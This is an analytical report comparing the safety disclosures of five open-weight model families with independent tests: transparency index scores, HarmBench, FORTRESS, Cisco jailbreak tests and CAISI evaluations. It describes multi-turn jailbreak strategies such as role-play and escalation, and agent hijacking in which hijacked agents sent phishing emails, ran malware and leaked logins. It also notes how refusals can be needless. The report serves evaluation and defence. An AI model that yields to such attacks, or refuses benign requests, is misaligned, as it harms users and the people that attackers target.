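Wan and colleagues publish the group scores as percentages and, for most of the individual points, name the companies that earned them. They don't say what Mistral's point was for, but it must be for security of the weights. They name every company that earned any of the first three mitigation points, and Mistral isn't among them, while no company earned the fourth.

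The five developers earned 148 points in total, but only seven came from these ten indicators. Five of those seven were for lists. No developer earned the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results, or the point for showing how well its mitigations worked. All five earned the equivalent point for evaluating capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help to sell a model, while published risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

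Wan and colleagues point out that outsiders can use a developer's list of risks to decide what to test, although the list may be narrower than one that independent researchers would draw up. If the developer also states which mitigation addresses which risk, outsiders can check whether that mitigation works. None of the five developers earned the point for stating this. Their lists show which risks each company considered but include no results for outsiders to check.

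Because so few points are available, small changes to the selection of indicators can change the ranking. For example, one indicator covers the security of the weights, which doesn't affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Without that indicator, Google and DeepSeek tie at two points, and Mistral drops to zero, the same as Alibaba.

Adding five downstream indicators changes the order even more. These indicators concern mitigations, such as safeguards that a developer recommends to companies building on its model. Google earned all five points, Meta and Mistral four each, Alibaba two and DeepSeek none. This brings Google to eight points out of 15, Meta and Mistral to five each, and Alibaba and DeepSeek to two each, so DeepSeek falls from second place to joint last.

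Either selection is reasonable, so anyone comparing the scores with test results should choose one before looking at the results. The ten indicators fit tests of the bare weights better, because many downstream mitigations are absent when someone downloads a model and runs it by itself.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies, received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, which is another reason not to read much into their places in the order. Of the other 12 points, DeepSeek earned nine, including two for the lists of risks and mitigations, and Alibaba earned three, including two for mitigations offered to outside developers and business customers.

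### Why Llama 4 missed the point for risk evaluation

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the scored reports. For each indicator, its *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta's answer, the scorers' reason for their decision, the rule for awarding the point, and an invented example of a good answer.

To earn the point for indicator 48, risk evaluation, a developer must evaluate the model's risks before release and publish the results at release. The results must include "precise quantifications of the model's behavior" and cover most of the risks the developer listed for indicator 47. Meta earned the point for indicator 47 by quoting the Llama 4 model card, which names three critical areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, child safety, and cyberattacks.

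For indicator 48, Meta quoted a procedure from its Frontier AI Framework, a company policy on risk. Under this procedure, staff assess the risk that remains after testing and mitigation, and other teams review the assessment. Company leaders then ask for more testing, require more protections or approve the release.

The scorers didn't award a point for this answer because Meta said it assesses risk but hadn't published its findings. They also couldn't tell whether the assessments covered the risks on Meta's list or whether they produced any precise figures.

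The example answer is much shorter than Meta's but would have been enough. It names HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and gives an attack success rate for each of five risks, such as 0.10 for cybersecurity and 0.12 for designing biological weapons.

Meta scored zero even though the model card passage it quoted for indicator 47 describes expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, as well as tests of whether it could automate cyberattacks. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not create a plausible risk of catastrophic cyber outcomes, but the passage has no figures. Under the eight questions for coding model cards, this would be coded "partly" for dangerous-capability tests, because Meta gives a conclusion without results. The Index has no middle grade, so a developer that ran tests and kept the figures private gets the same zero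 as one that ran none.

A developer can also lose the point by publishing late. DeepSeek, for example, added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper after release, which was too late to meet the rule. According to Stanford HAI, Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which may be one reason it did not get the point either.

Meta's answer on mitigations, indicator 52, failed for two other reasons. Meta first wrote that it applied "a range of techniques" after the main training run, including "the right level of safety data at each stage", which the scorers found too vague. Meta then added Llama Guard 4, the latest version of its guard model, to its answer. The scorers rejected this too, because the indicator covers changes to the main model.

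The scorers were right not to count a separate guard model, but the missing point is weak evidence about how much safety training Llama 4 received. In the two-sentence example answer for indicator 52, an imaginary developer says that it used only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, two standard training methods, to address risks. Meta could have earned the point with a similarly plain list of its own methods.

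Two of the other indicators match meanings of agreement set out earlier. To earn indicator 49, a developer has to release the code and prompts from its risk evaluation, which outsiders need to reproduce it. To earn indicator 54, it has to publish risk results from before and after its mitigations, which would be direct evidence of their effect. In the example answer for indicator 54, the attack success rate for cybersecurity falls from 0.56 to 0.10. If Meta had published both figures for Llama 4, outsiders could have tested whether the released weights gave a rate near the lower one. None of the five developers earned either point. Of all 13 companies, only IBM earned indicator 49, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned indicator 54.

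### The models behind the scores

Three of the five scores are for open-weight models: Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Google's score is for Gemini 2.5 and Mistral's is for Mistral Medium 3, which the companies offered only through their own or partners' services.

The mismatch arises because the team scored each company's flagship model. Companies that submitted reports chose their flagship as of May 2025 in consultation with the team, considering the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Google's flagship by those criteria was Gemini. When asked about open weights, Google answered that Gemini 2.5 Pro "is not an open model" and pointed to Gemma 3 (Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*). Google received no point for Gemma's weights because the team was scoring Gemini.

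Some of Google's 41 points may also apply to Gemma. A policy that protects whistleblowers, for example, would cover employees whichever model they work on. The points on risks and mitigations are harder to transfer. The report describes how Google filtered Gemini's training data and then trained the model to follow its policies. Google may have treated Gemma the same way, but someone would have to check Gemma's own documents to find out. The point for security of the weights doesn't transfer, since Google publishes Gemma's weights.

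The problem is worse for Mistral. Its only point on the ten indicators is for protecting the weights of a closed model, so the indicators provide no information about its open-weight models. Mistral's score of 18 also doesn't cover the refusal rates it published for Mistral Large 4, a model it released more than a year after the team chose which products to score.

Meta's score of 31 points is for one open-weight model, Llama 4, and not for the whole Llama family. Meta published a technical report for Llama 3 but, as Stanford HAI notes, not for Llama 4. The score is therefore a poor guide to what Meta disclosed about Llama 3, and it predates the model card for Muse Glimmer.

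*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, comes closer to a score for Gemma. It rated the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the European Union's AI Act, with a maximum of 42 points. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 31, against an average of 26.9. Two small Llama 3.2 models also scored 31, although Google is ten points ahead of Meta in the Index. The two results are compatible because they cover different models and questions, but they show that Google's lead in the Index can't simply be assumed to apply to Gemma. *MÖVE* can't replace the ten indicators either, because its total is a score for legal documentation, not for safety tests.

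Anyone using the Index to compare the five open-weight families can therefore either keep only Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose scores are for open-weight models, or keep all five and treat the scores as a measure of how open each company was about its flagship in 2025. The second approach could still be useful if companies have consistent disclosure habits, but the scores would relate only indirectly to the behavior of Gemma or Mistral's open models.

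### What the team claims to measure

Wan and colleagues describe the Index as "specifically designed to measure the transparency of AI companies", in contrast to benchmarks, which measure the capabilities and risks of the technology. Stanford HAI defines a transparent company as one that tells the public a good deal about how it works. Wan and colleagues also warn against assuming that a company that releases its weights will be open about anything else. The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but largely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all finished in the bottom half, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also points out.

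Scores vary widely between companies working under similar pressures, so Wan and colleagues argue that transparency depends mostly on how much each company prioritizes it. This is a claim about willingness to disclose. They do not claim that higher-scoring companies have safer models, and their scoring rules would not support that conclusion.

Under the rules, a developer can earn points for admitting that it did not follow a practice as well as for following it. It can earn the point for outside evaluation before release by stating that nobody outside the company evaluated the model, and the point for contracted evaluators by stating that it hired none. If it reports that it did nothing after the main training run to reduce the model's risks, it can earn four of the five mitigation points, all except the one for security of the weights.

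This is sensible in a measure of transparency, because users are better off knowing that a model has no protections. But it means a developer could do no safety work, say so in two or three sentences, and earn six of the ten points on risks and mitigations, twice as many as Google earned for Gemini.

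## Choosing independent measurements of behavior

A developer can earn Index points by admitting that it did no safety work, so the only way to find out how a model behaves is to run it. Researchers, a security company and a government institute have run models from some or all of the five families. They sent different requests, used different judges and got different rankings. Anyone comparing disclosure with behavior should therefore choose the tests before looking at the results and know what each test can miss.

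### Plain harmful requests

The simplest approach is to send harmful requests without disguising them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tests so that researchers can compare models on the same material. It comes from the Stanford center that publishes the Index's scored reports, and Kevin Klyman, who worked on it, was later a lead author of the 2025 Index.

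SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse, on subjects such as self-harm and child abuse. HarmBench has 321 requests on subjects including harassment, misinformation and chemical weapons. Anthropic Red Team reuses attacks from conversations in which testers tried to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. BBQ has multiple-choice questions about social bias, so it doesn't measure refusals.

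Two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the answers on every benchmark except BBQ, and the researchers average their scores, with 1 being the safest. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges partly because other models sometimes declined to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of the HarmBench answers from DBRX, a model with weak safeguards. Such failures occurred mainly on the more harmful answers, so a judge that skips them can make an unsafe model look safer than it is.

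The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the scores from HELM's October 2025 release. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.91 across five tests and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.87. Nearly all of that difference comes from HarmBench, where Llama scored 0.66 and DeepSeek 0.47. Their totals on the other four tests were almost the same (3.87 and 3.86), so averaging shrinks the HarmBench gap to a fifth of its size.

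HELM's newer release, v1.17.0, covers 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's page on that release's data, *HarmBench*, labels the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The lab gives *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest* the same label. On HarmBench, the label fits the leading closed models better than the open ones. GPT-5 had already reached 0.98 in October 2025, but Llama and DeepSeek had plenty of room to improve.

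A good HarmBench score on HELM is also weak evidence of how a model handles disguised requests. The original HarmBench used 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, while HELM sends the requests as they are. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried an automated jailbreak on nine models, the models' scores fell by about 26% on average. Llama 3 70B dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, and Llama 3 8B from 0.73 to 0.63. The smaller Llama was safer in both conditions, so one model's score can't represent its whole family.

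AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark, takes its risk categories from developers' policies and from regulations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Qwen3-235B scored 0.79 in the October 2025 release, Llama 4 Maverick 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 0.48, where 1 is again the safest. The three models ranked in the same order in each of the benchmark's four groups of categories. All three did worst on "system and operational risks", with 0.61 for Qwen, 0.55 for Llama and 0.28 for DeepSeek.

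These figures date from October 2025 and don't cover Mistral or Gemma (Google's entry was the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, credits Alibaba with "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" and advises Mistral to improve its "weak safety benchmark performance". Its letter grades for "current harms" (C- for Alibaba, D- for Meta and DeepSeek, and F for Mistral) are less useful here, because the reviewers also considered matters such as watermarking, user privacy and military use.

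### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench but be useless. XSTest checks for excessive refusal with 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but alarmingly worded, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Paul Röttger, who compiled the list of Mistral 7B's answers, also led the work on XSTest. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, two people and GPT-4 labeled the answers in the original evaluation. HELM uses only models to label them.

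Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.97 on XSTest and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.95. Llama's lead on HarmBench therefore doesn't seem to come from refusing every prompt that sounds dangerous. But HELM gives a single XSTest score, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek lost points for refusing harmless requests or for answering harmful ones.

Separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals are more informative than a single score. Scale AI, an AI data company, reports both for FORTRESS, a test of misuse relevant to national security and public safety. Lower is better on each. In September 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.4 for harmful answers and 0.5 for needless refusals, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 40.1 and 5.0.

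Llama 3.1 70B is a counterexample to the trade-off suggested by those two models' scores, in which a developer has to accept more needless refusals to get fewer harmful answers. It scored 44.2 for harmful answers, not much worse than Maverick, and 1.1 for needless refusals, about a fifth of Maverick's score.

### Jailbreaks in one message and over a conversation

Chang and colleagues at Cisco tested one model from each of the five families and three from other developers. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 separate prompts drawn at random from a private Cisco database. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced harmful content, revealed private information such as its standing instructions, or otherwise bypassed its restrictions, so the attack success rate covers more than harmful answers.

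In the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo attacked the tested model, adapting its messages to the model's replies. The attacks covered 96 malicious goals and used five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. Conversations averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each attack had achieved its goal.

| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success | Range across the five multi-turn strategies |
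|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 81.8–89.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 19.8–32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 81.8–91.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 71.5–86.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 89.2–95.0% |

Qwen had the lowest single-turn rate of the five, but its multi-turn rate was almost seven times as high. Four of the five models failed about 80% of the time or more against a persistent attacker. Anyone who looked only at the single-turn rates would conclude that these models resist most attacks.

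Some of the differences between models are too small to interpret. With 1,024 prompts, a rate of about 15% has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so the single-turn test can distinguish Qwen from Mistral but not Gemma from Llama. The multi-turn test is less precise. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 per model if they divided them evenly. A rate of 86% would then have a margin of about nine points. If they meant 499 for each model, the margin would be about three points, and Llama and Qwen would still be tied.

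Gemma's multi-turn result stands out whichever reading is right, but the model has only 1 billion parameters, while the Qwen model has 32 billion and the Llama model 70 billion. Over a long conversation, such a small model may lose track of the request or write code that doesn't work, and a judge may then decide that the attack failed. Gemma's safeguards may also be better, though its single-turn rate gives little sign of that, since it was close to those of Qwen and Llama. Chang and colleagues recommend comparing different sizes within a family, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

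Cisco sells AI security products and ran the tests with one of them, AI Validation. Its report recommends that companies add outside filters to open-weight models, so high attack success rates are good for Cisco's business. Cisco has a reason to find high rates for every model, but no obvious reason to favor Qwen over Mistral. Its commercial interest therefore casts more doubt on the size of the rates than on the models' ranking.

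Because the prompts are private, outsiders can't repeat the single-turn test exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old model by November 2025, and using it as both attacker and judge could produce false positives or false negatives. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may include both.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study of 15 closed models, shows that multi-turn attacks don't always work better than single-turn attacks. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% in single-turn tests to 73.4% in multi-turn tests, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 34.7 points. A model's resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to the other.

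They also found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, lowered its multi-turn rate by 44.8 points. Open-weight models can have such settings too, so test results from one setting may not apply to the others.

### Agent hijacking and the government's tests of DeepSeek

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models for vulnerability to jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and to agent hijacking, in which the user is usually the victim. It compared them with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

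According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

A ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked. If attackers hijacked the American models in 1% of attempts, a rate 12 times as high would be 12%, which would worry a company that uses agents. If they succeeded in 8%, it would be 96%, which would make DeepSeek's agents unusable with any untrusted data.

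NIST found that with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Cisco's single-turn rate of 18.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 is compatible with this, because the two teams tested different releases and Cisco averaged over a random mix of prompts, many of which may have been weak attacks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer, describes in more detail how the center now runs such tests. In the hijacking tests, the model works as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI first finds the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model, then measures how often that attack succeeds in new scenarios. This imitates a prepared attacker and produces higher success rates than averaging over all 31 attacks would.

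To test jailbreaks, CAISI sends 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests and again picks the most effective public jailbreak for each model. It measures both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail its answers contain, because a jailbroken model may give an answer that is useless to the attacker. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so a compliance rate such as the 94% for R1-0528 may overstate how much help an attacker would get.

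The comparison with American models may also mix differences between the models with the effects of filters on online services. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' services. That can be true of DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. In its 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI used the closed models through online services with their usual filters on, and ran the open-weight models without added filters.

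If CAISI did the same in 2025, it compared DeepSeek's weights without filters to American models with filters. That comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the two, but it exaggerates how much better the American developers trained their weights. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, but NIST's announcement combines the American models in one figure.

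CAISI also has a political interest in the result. It is a US government body that assessed a Chinese company's models under a presidential plan, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Its findings are still worth taking seriously, because DeepSeek-R1 also did badly on HarmBench, AIR-Bench and FORTRESS, which other organizations run. CAISI also concluded in 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, which one wouldn't expect from an evaluator set on condemning Chinese AI.

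The 2025 evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easy to attack. But it included no Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Gemma models, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's were easier to attack than theirs.

### Differences between subjects

A refusal rate also depends on the subject of the requests. For *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios on each of seven subjects and made two prompts from each scenario, one asking the model to identify a harm and the other asking for help committing it. Five models, one from each family, answered every prompt three times, giving 4,200 answers.

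Gemma 3 27B, one of the tested models, also rated the harmful guidance in each answer from 1 to 5, and Bugaud counted a score of 3 or more as compliance. The models were compressed to run on local hardware and had no system prompt. The requests were direct and used no jailbreaks.

When the prompt asked for help, the five models together complied in 14.7% of cases involving human trafficking and 85.7% of those involving surveillance. The rates for corruption, environmental crime and election manipulation were between 21.7% and 25.0%. The rate was 49.7% for labor abuses and 69.7% for scientific fraud.

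Individual models' compliance varied just as much by topic. Mistral Nemo complied with 26.7% of the trafficking requests and all the surveillance requests. A test with nine trafficking requests for every surveillance request would give it a compliance rate of 34%. Reversing those proportions would raise the same model's rate to 93%. Llama 3.3 complied with none of the environmental crime requests and 51.7% of the surveillance requests.

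Even these subjects may be too broad. Within labor abuses, the models never helped to exploit migrants but complied with 84.4% of the requests about monitoring workers. Overall, the subject accounted for 36% of the variation in Bugaud's results and the model for only 15%. This supports Bugaud's recommendation that model cards report results by subject instead of a single safety score.

Averaged over the seven subjects, compliance was 16.0% for Llama, 39.8% for Qwen, 44.3% for Gemma, 50.5% for DeepSeek and 57.4% for Mistral. The order was fairly stable from one subject to another. Bugaud compared the rankings for all 21 pairs of subjects and found that the two rankings in every pair agreed more than they disagreed. If the pairs were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in two million. But all 21 comparisons reuse the same seven rankings, so the evidence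 for a stable order is weaker than that figure implies. Bugaud notes that the three families in the middle are not clearly separated.

The compliance rate also depends on the cutoff. If only scores of 4 or 5 count, the rate falls from 14.7% to 1.7% for trafficking and from 85.7% to 56.7% for surveillance. Most of the compliant answers about trafficking were therefore only moderately helpful, while many of those about surveillance were more helpful.

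No person checked the ratings. Llama 3.3 rated 140 of the answers as a second judge and agreed very well with Gemma on compliance (94.9% of cases, kappa 0.90), but two models can make the same mistakes. Bugaud also chose the subjects to contrast harms that have their own criminal laws in the United States with harms that don't, so a random selection might have produced a smaller spread.

The choice of models complicates the comparison between families. Llama 3.3, the safest model, was also the largest, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Nemo, the least safe, was the smallest, with 12 billion. The DeepSeek model had 32 billion, so it must be the distilled version of R1 built on a Qwen model, and its refusals may partly reflect Alibaba's work on Qwen.

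### Behavior after fine-tuning

In all these tests, nobody had deliberately removed the models' safeguards. Because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. A low attack success rate shows that prompting alone often fails, but someone with the skill to modify the weights could still misuse the model.

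The rates still matter for the many people who use an unmodified model, and for companies that put one in a product. They are a less reliable guide for companies that fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose, such as customer service, because further training may unintentionally weaken the safeguards.

Measuring how additional training changes the models' safety ranking would require testing each model, giving them all the same training, and testing them again with the same requests. The ranking could easily change. Suppose one model complies with 10% of harmful requests before the training and 90% afterwards, while another goes from 30% to 40%. The first model would be safer as released but less safe than the second after the training. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison for the five families.

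### How the order of the families changes

One more test covers all five families and gives a very different result. *Harmful misguidance*, from Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, measures whether a model warns users who describe risky behavior. Recognizing the danger matters more than refusing here, because the user isn't asking for help with a crime. DeepSeek V3 (the March 2025 version) scored 92.8%, Gemma 3 27B 91.4%, Mistral Small 3.1 90.9%, Qwen 2.5 Max 89.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 89.3%. Qwen 2.5 Max is a weak stand-in for its family, because Alibaba never released its weights.

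The table ranks the models from safest to least safe. FORTRESS is ranked by harmful answers alone.

| Test | 1 (safest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench on HELM | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | – |
| AIR-Bench | Qwen3-235B | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – |
| FORTRESS | Llama 4 Maverick | Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek-R1 | – |
| Chang and colleagues, single-turn | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-1B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3.1 | Mistral Large 2 |
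| Chang and colleagues, multi-turn | Gemma-3-1B | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
| Bugaud, seven subjects | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
| Giskard, warnings | DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral Small 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 Max | Llama 4 Maverick |

Every family except Mistral comes first in at least one row. Rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from -1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. The correlation between Bugaud's order and Cisco's single-turn order is 0.7, which could be chance, since 14 of the 120 possible orders of five families would agree with Bugaud's at least as well. Bugaud's order has a correlation of only 0.1 with Cisco's multi-turn order and -0.7 with Giskard's.

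Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Giskard also tested the original DeepSeek V3, which scored 89.0%. Using that release instead of the March 2025 version would move DeepSeek from first place to last.

Different tests can rank the same models differently. Cisco and Bugaud both tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, though Bugaud used compressed copies. In Bugaud's test, Llama complied with 16.0% of direct requests and Qwen with 39.8%. In Cisco's single-turn test, Llama's attack success rate was four points higher than Qwen's, and in the multi-turn test the two were nearly equal. Meta's safety training seems to have worked much better than Alibaba's against direct requests, but to have given Llama no advantage against jailbreaks.

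Averaging the rows into one safety ranking would hide such differences, and the ranking would depend on how many tests of each kind were included. It is better to compare the disclosures separately with Cisco's single-turn results, its multi-turn results and Bugaud's results. They cover open-weight models from all five families and measure refusals and resistance to attack, which the developers' safety documents describe most often.

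Mistral's ranking looks more certain than any other family's because it comes last in all three tests, but both of its models, Large 2 and Nemo, date from July 2024 and are older than all the others tested. Their results may reflect the lower level of safety training common at that time as well as how much Mistral did.

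## Checking a developer's claims against outside tests of the same model

The ranking of the five families changes from test to test, partly because the testers chose models of different sizes and ages. Checking a developer's claim against an outside test of the same model avoids that problem, but the comparison can still be misleading. Two teams can both report results for "DeepSeek-R1" even though they ran different model files, used different filters and defined refusal differently.

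### Matching the conditions

The evaluator copies the developer's claim word for word, with its date and source, then records seven conditions for both the developer's test and the outside test.

1. **Checkpoint.** This is the exact saved version of the weights. DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 have similar names but are separate releases. Compression matters too. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision instead of the full 16-bit, because Z.ai itself seems to serve the 8-bit version to its users.
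2. **Weights or hosted service.** CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It warns that tests through a company's online service may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.
3. **System prompt.** These are the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower.
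4. **Guard model on or off.** The record should list every filter on prompts or answers. In the same assessment, CAISI switched off the filters around Claude Opus 4.8 to measure its abilities and left them on to measure its safeguards, so "Opus 4.8" refers to two different systems.
5. **Sampling settings.** These include the reasoning mode, the maximum length of an answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The number of attempts matters most for safety. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.
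6. **Test set.** The name of a benchmark isn't enough. The original HarmBench combined its requests with jailbreaks, while Stanford's HELM sends them undisguised.
7. **Judge.** The record should include the cutoff as well as the person or model that applied it, since a stricter cutoff lowered the compliance rates in Bugaud's test.

If one condition differs, the outside result may still be useful if the evaluator can work out whether the difference would raise or lower it. For example, a filter on a hosted service makes attacks harder, so attacks that nearly always succeed there should also succeed against the model without the filter. A high refusal rate on the same service doesn't show that the model alone would refuse as often, because some of the refusals may come from the filter.

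### Reproducing a capability score first

Before testing a model's safety, an evaluator should try to reproduce one of the developer's published capability scores. CAISI (2026) did so in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, using GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model scored 90%. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives 90.1%.

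Evaluators can catch a faulty setup by comparing their result with the developer's published capability score. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro scores 72.9% on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning off, 89.1% in "high" mode and 90.1% in "max" mode. If CAISI had measured 73%, it would have known to check the reasoning mode. Safety results often don't reveal a faulty setup, because a badly configured model may produce garbled or unfinished answers, and a judge who finds nothing harmful in them will record the model as safe.

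This check catches only some mistakes. CAISI later estimated the uncertainty in V4's score at about two points, too much to distinguish max mode from high mode. The score also wouldn't reveal a filter, since few exam questions would trigger one. A compressed model might answer science questions as well as before but refuse fewer harmful requests. If the developer has published a safety score, the evaluator should try to reproduce that too.

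On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and token budgets. That may explain the gap, though the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are much closer (80.8% in DeepSeek's document and 79% in CAISI's). These results aren't enough evidence to call DeepSeek's figure wrong.

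### Setting claims beside results

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of how to present the comparison. It has sections on overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards. Each section opens with a short table giving CAISI's overall judgment, its results and the results the developer reported. CAISI adds a comment where its findings differ from the developer's.

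Z.ai had published results for only one of the four subjects. It claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on PortBench in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

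For the other three subjects, CAISI wrote that the developer did not self-report any results. The tables still include these entries, which is the most useful part of the format because readers can see which measurements have no matching disclosure.

The safeguards section also shows how an accurate claim could mislead. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit. If Z.ai had published a high refusal rate for malicious cyber requests, CAISI might have reproduced it, and readers could still have underestimated how much the model would help an attacker. Mistral makes this kind of claim when it reports a 96.6% refusal rate for Large 4.

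To compare many claims, it helps to add a verdict to CAISI's format:

- **Reproduced:** an outside test under similar conditions gave about the same result.
- **Contradicted:** an outside test under similar conditions gave a clearly different result.
- **True but narrower than it sounds:** the claim holds under the developer's conditions but not under others that a reader would expect it to cover.
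- **Uncheckable:** the claim is too vague to test, the test would require something the developer keeps private, or there is no claim at all.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. The *DeepSeek V4 Model Card* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the architecture, license, intended uses and training data, but includes no safety tests, protections against misuse or list of harms the model could assist. Judged on the card alone, V4 would get a "no" on all eight questions used earlier to code a release.

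In the card, DeepSeek writes that it doesn't intentionally collect personal information for pre-training and that it removes as much of it as possible from the data. Outsiders can't check these claims without access to the data. DeepSeek's terms of service apply to V4 when people use it through the company's own interface, but the downloadable weights are released under the MIT License, which doesn't restrict what people use them for.

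The technical report is much longer, but its sections on post-training, evaluation and limitations have no refusal rates or jailbreak tests either. Among many other evaluations, DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3,170 functional writing tasks in Chinese, and had people grade the model's work on 30 office tasks. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. The limitations discussed in the report are the complexity of the architecture and DeepSeek's incomplete understanding of two techniques that stabilized training.

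CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

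DeepSeek's claim that V4's reasoning is close to that of the leading closed models is therefore true but narrower than it sounds. CAISI reproduced the one score it tried to reproduce, but the model looked about six months more advanced on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks than on CAISI's.

For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also ran safeguard and hijacking tests on V4, using the weights without added filters. It found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than V4 and the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions less often than those models did.

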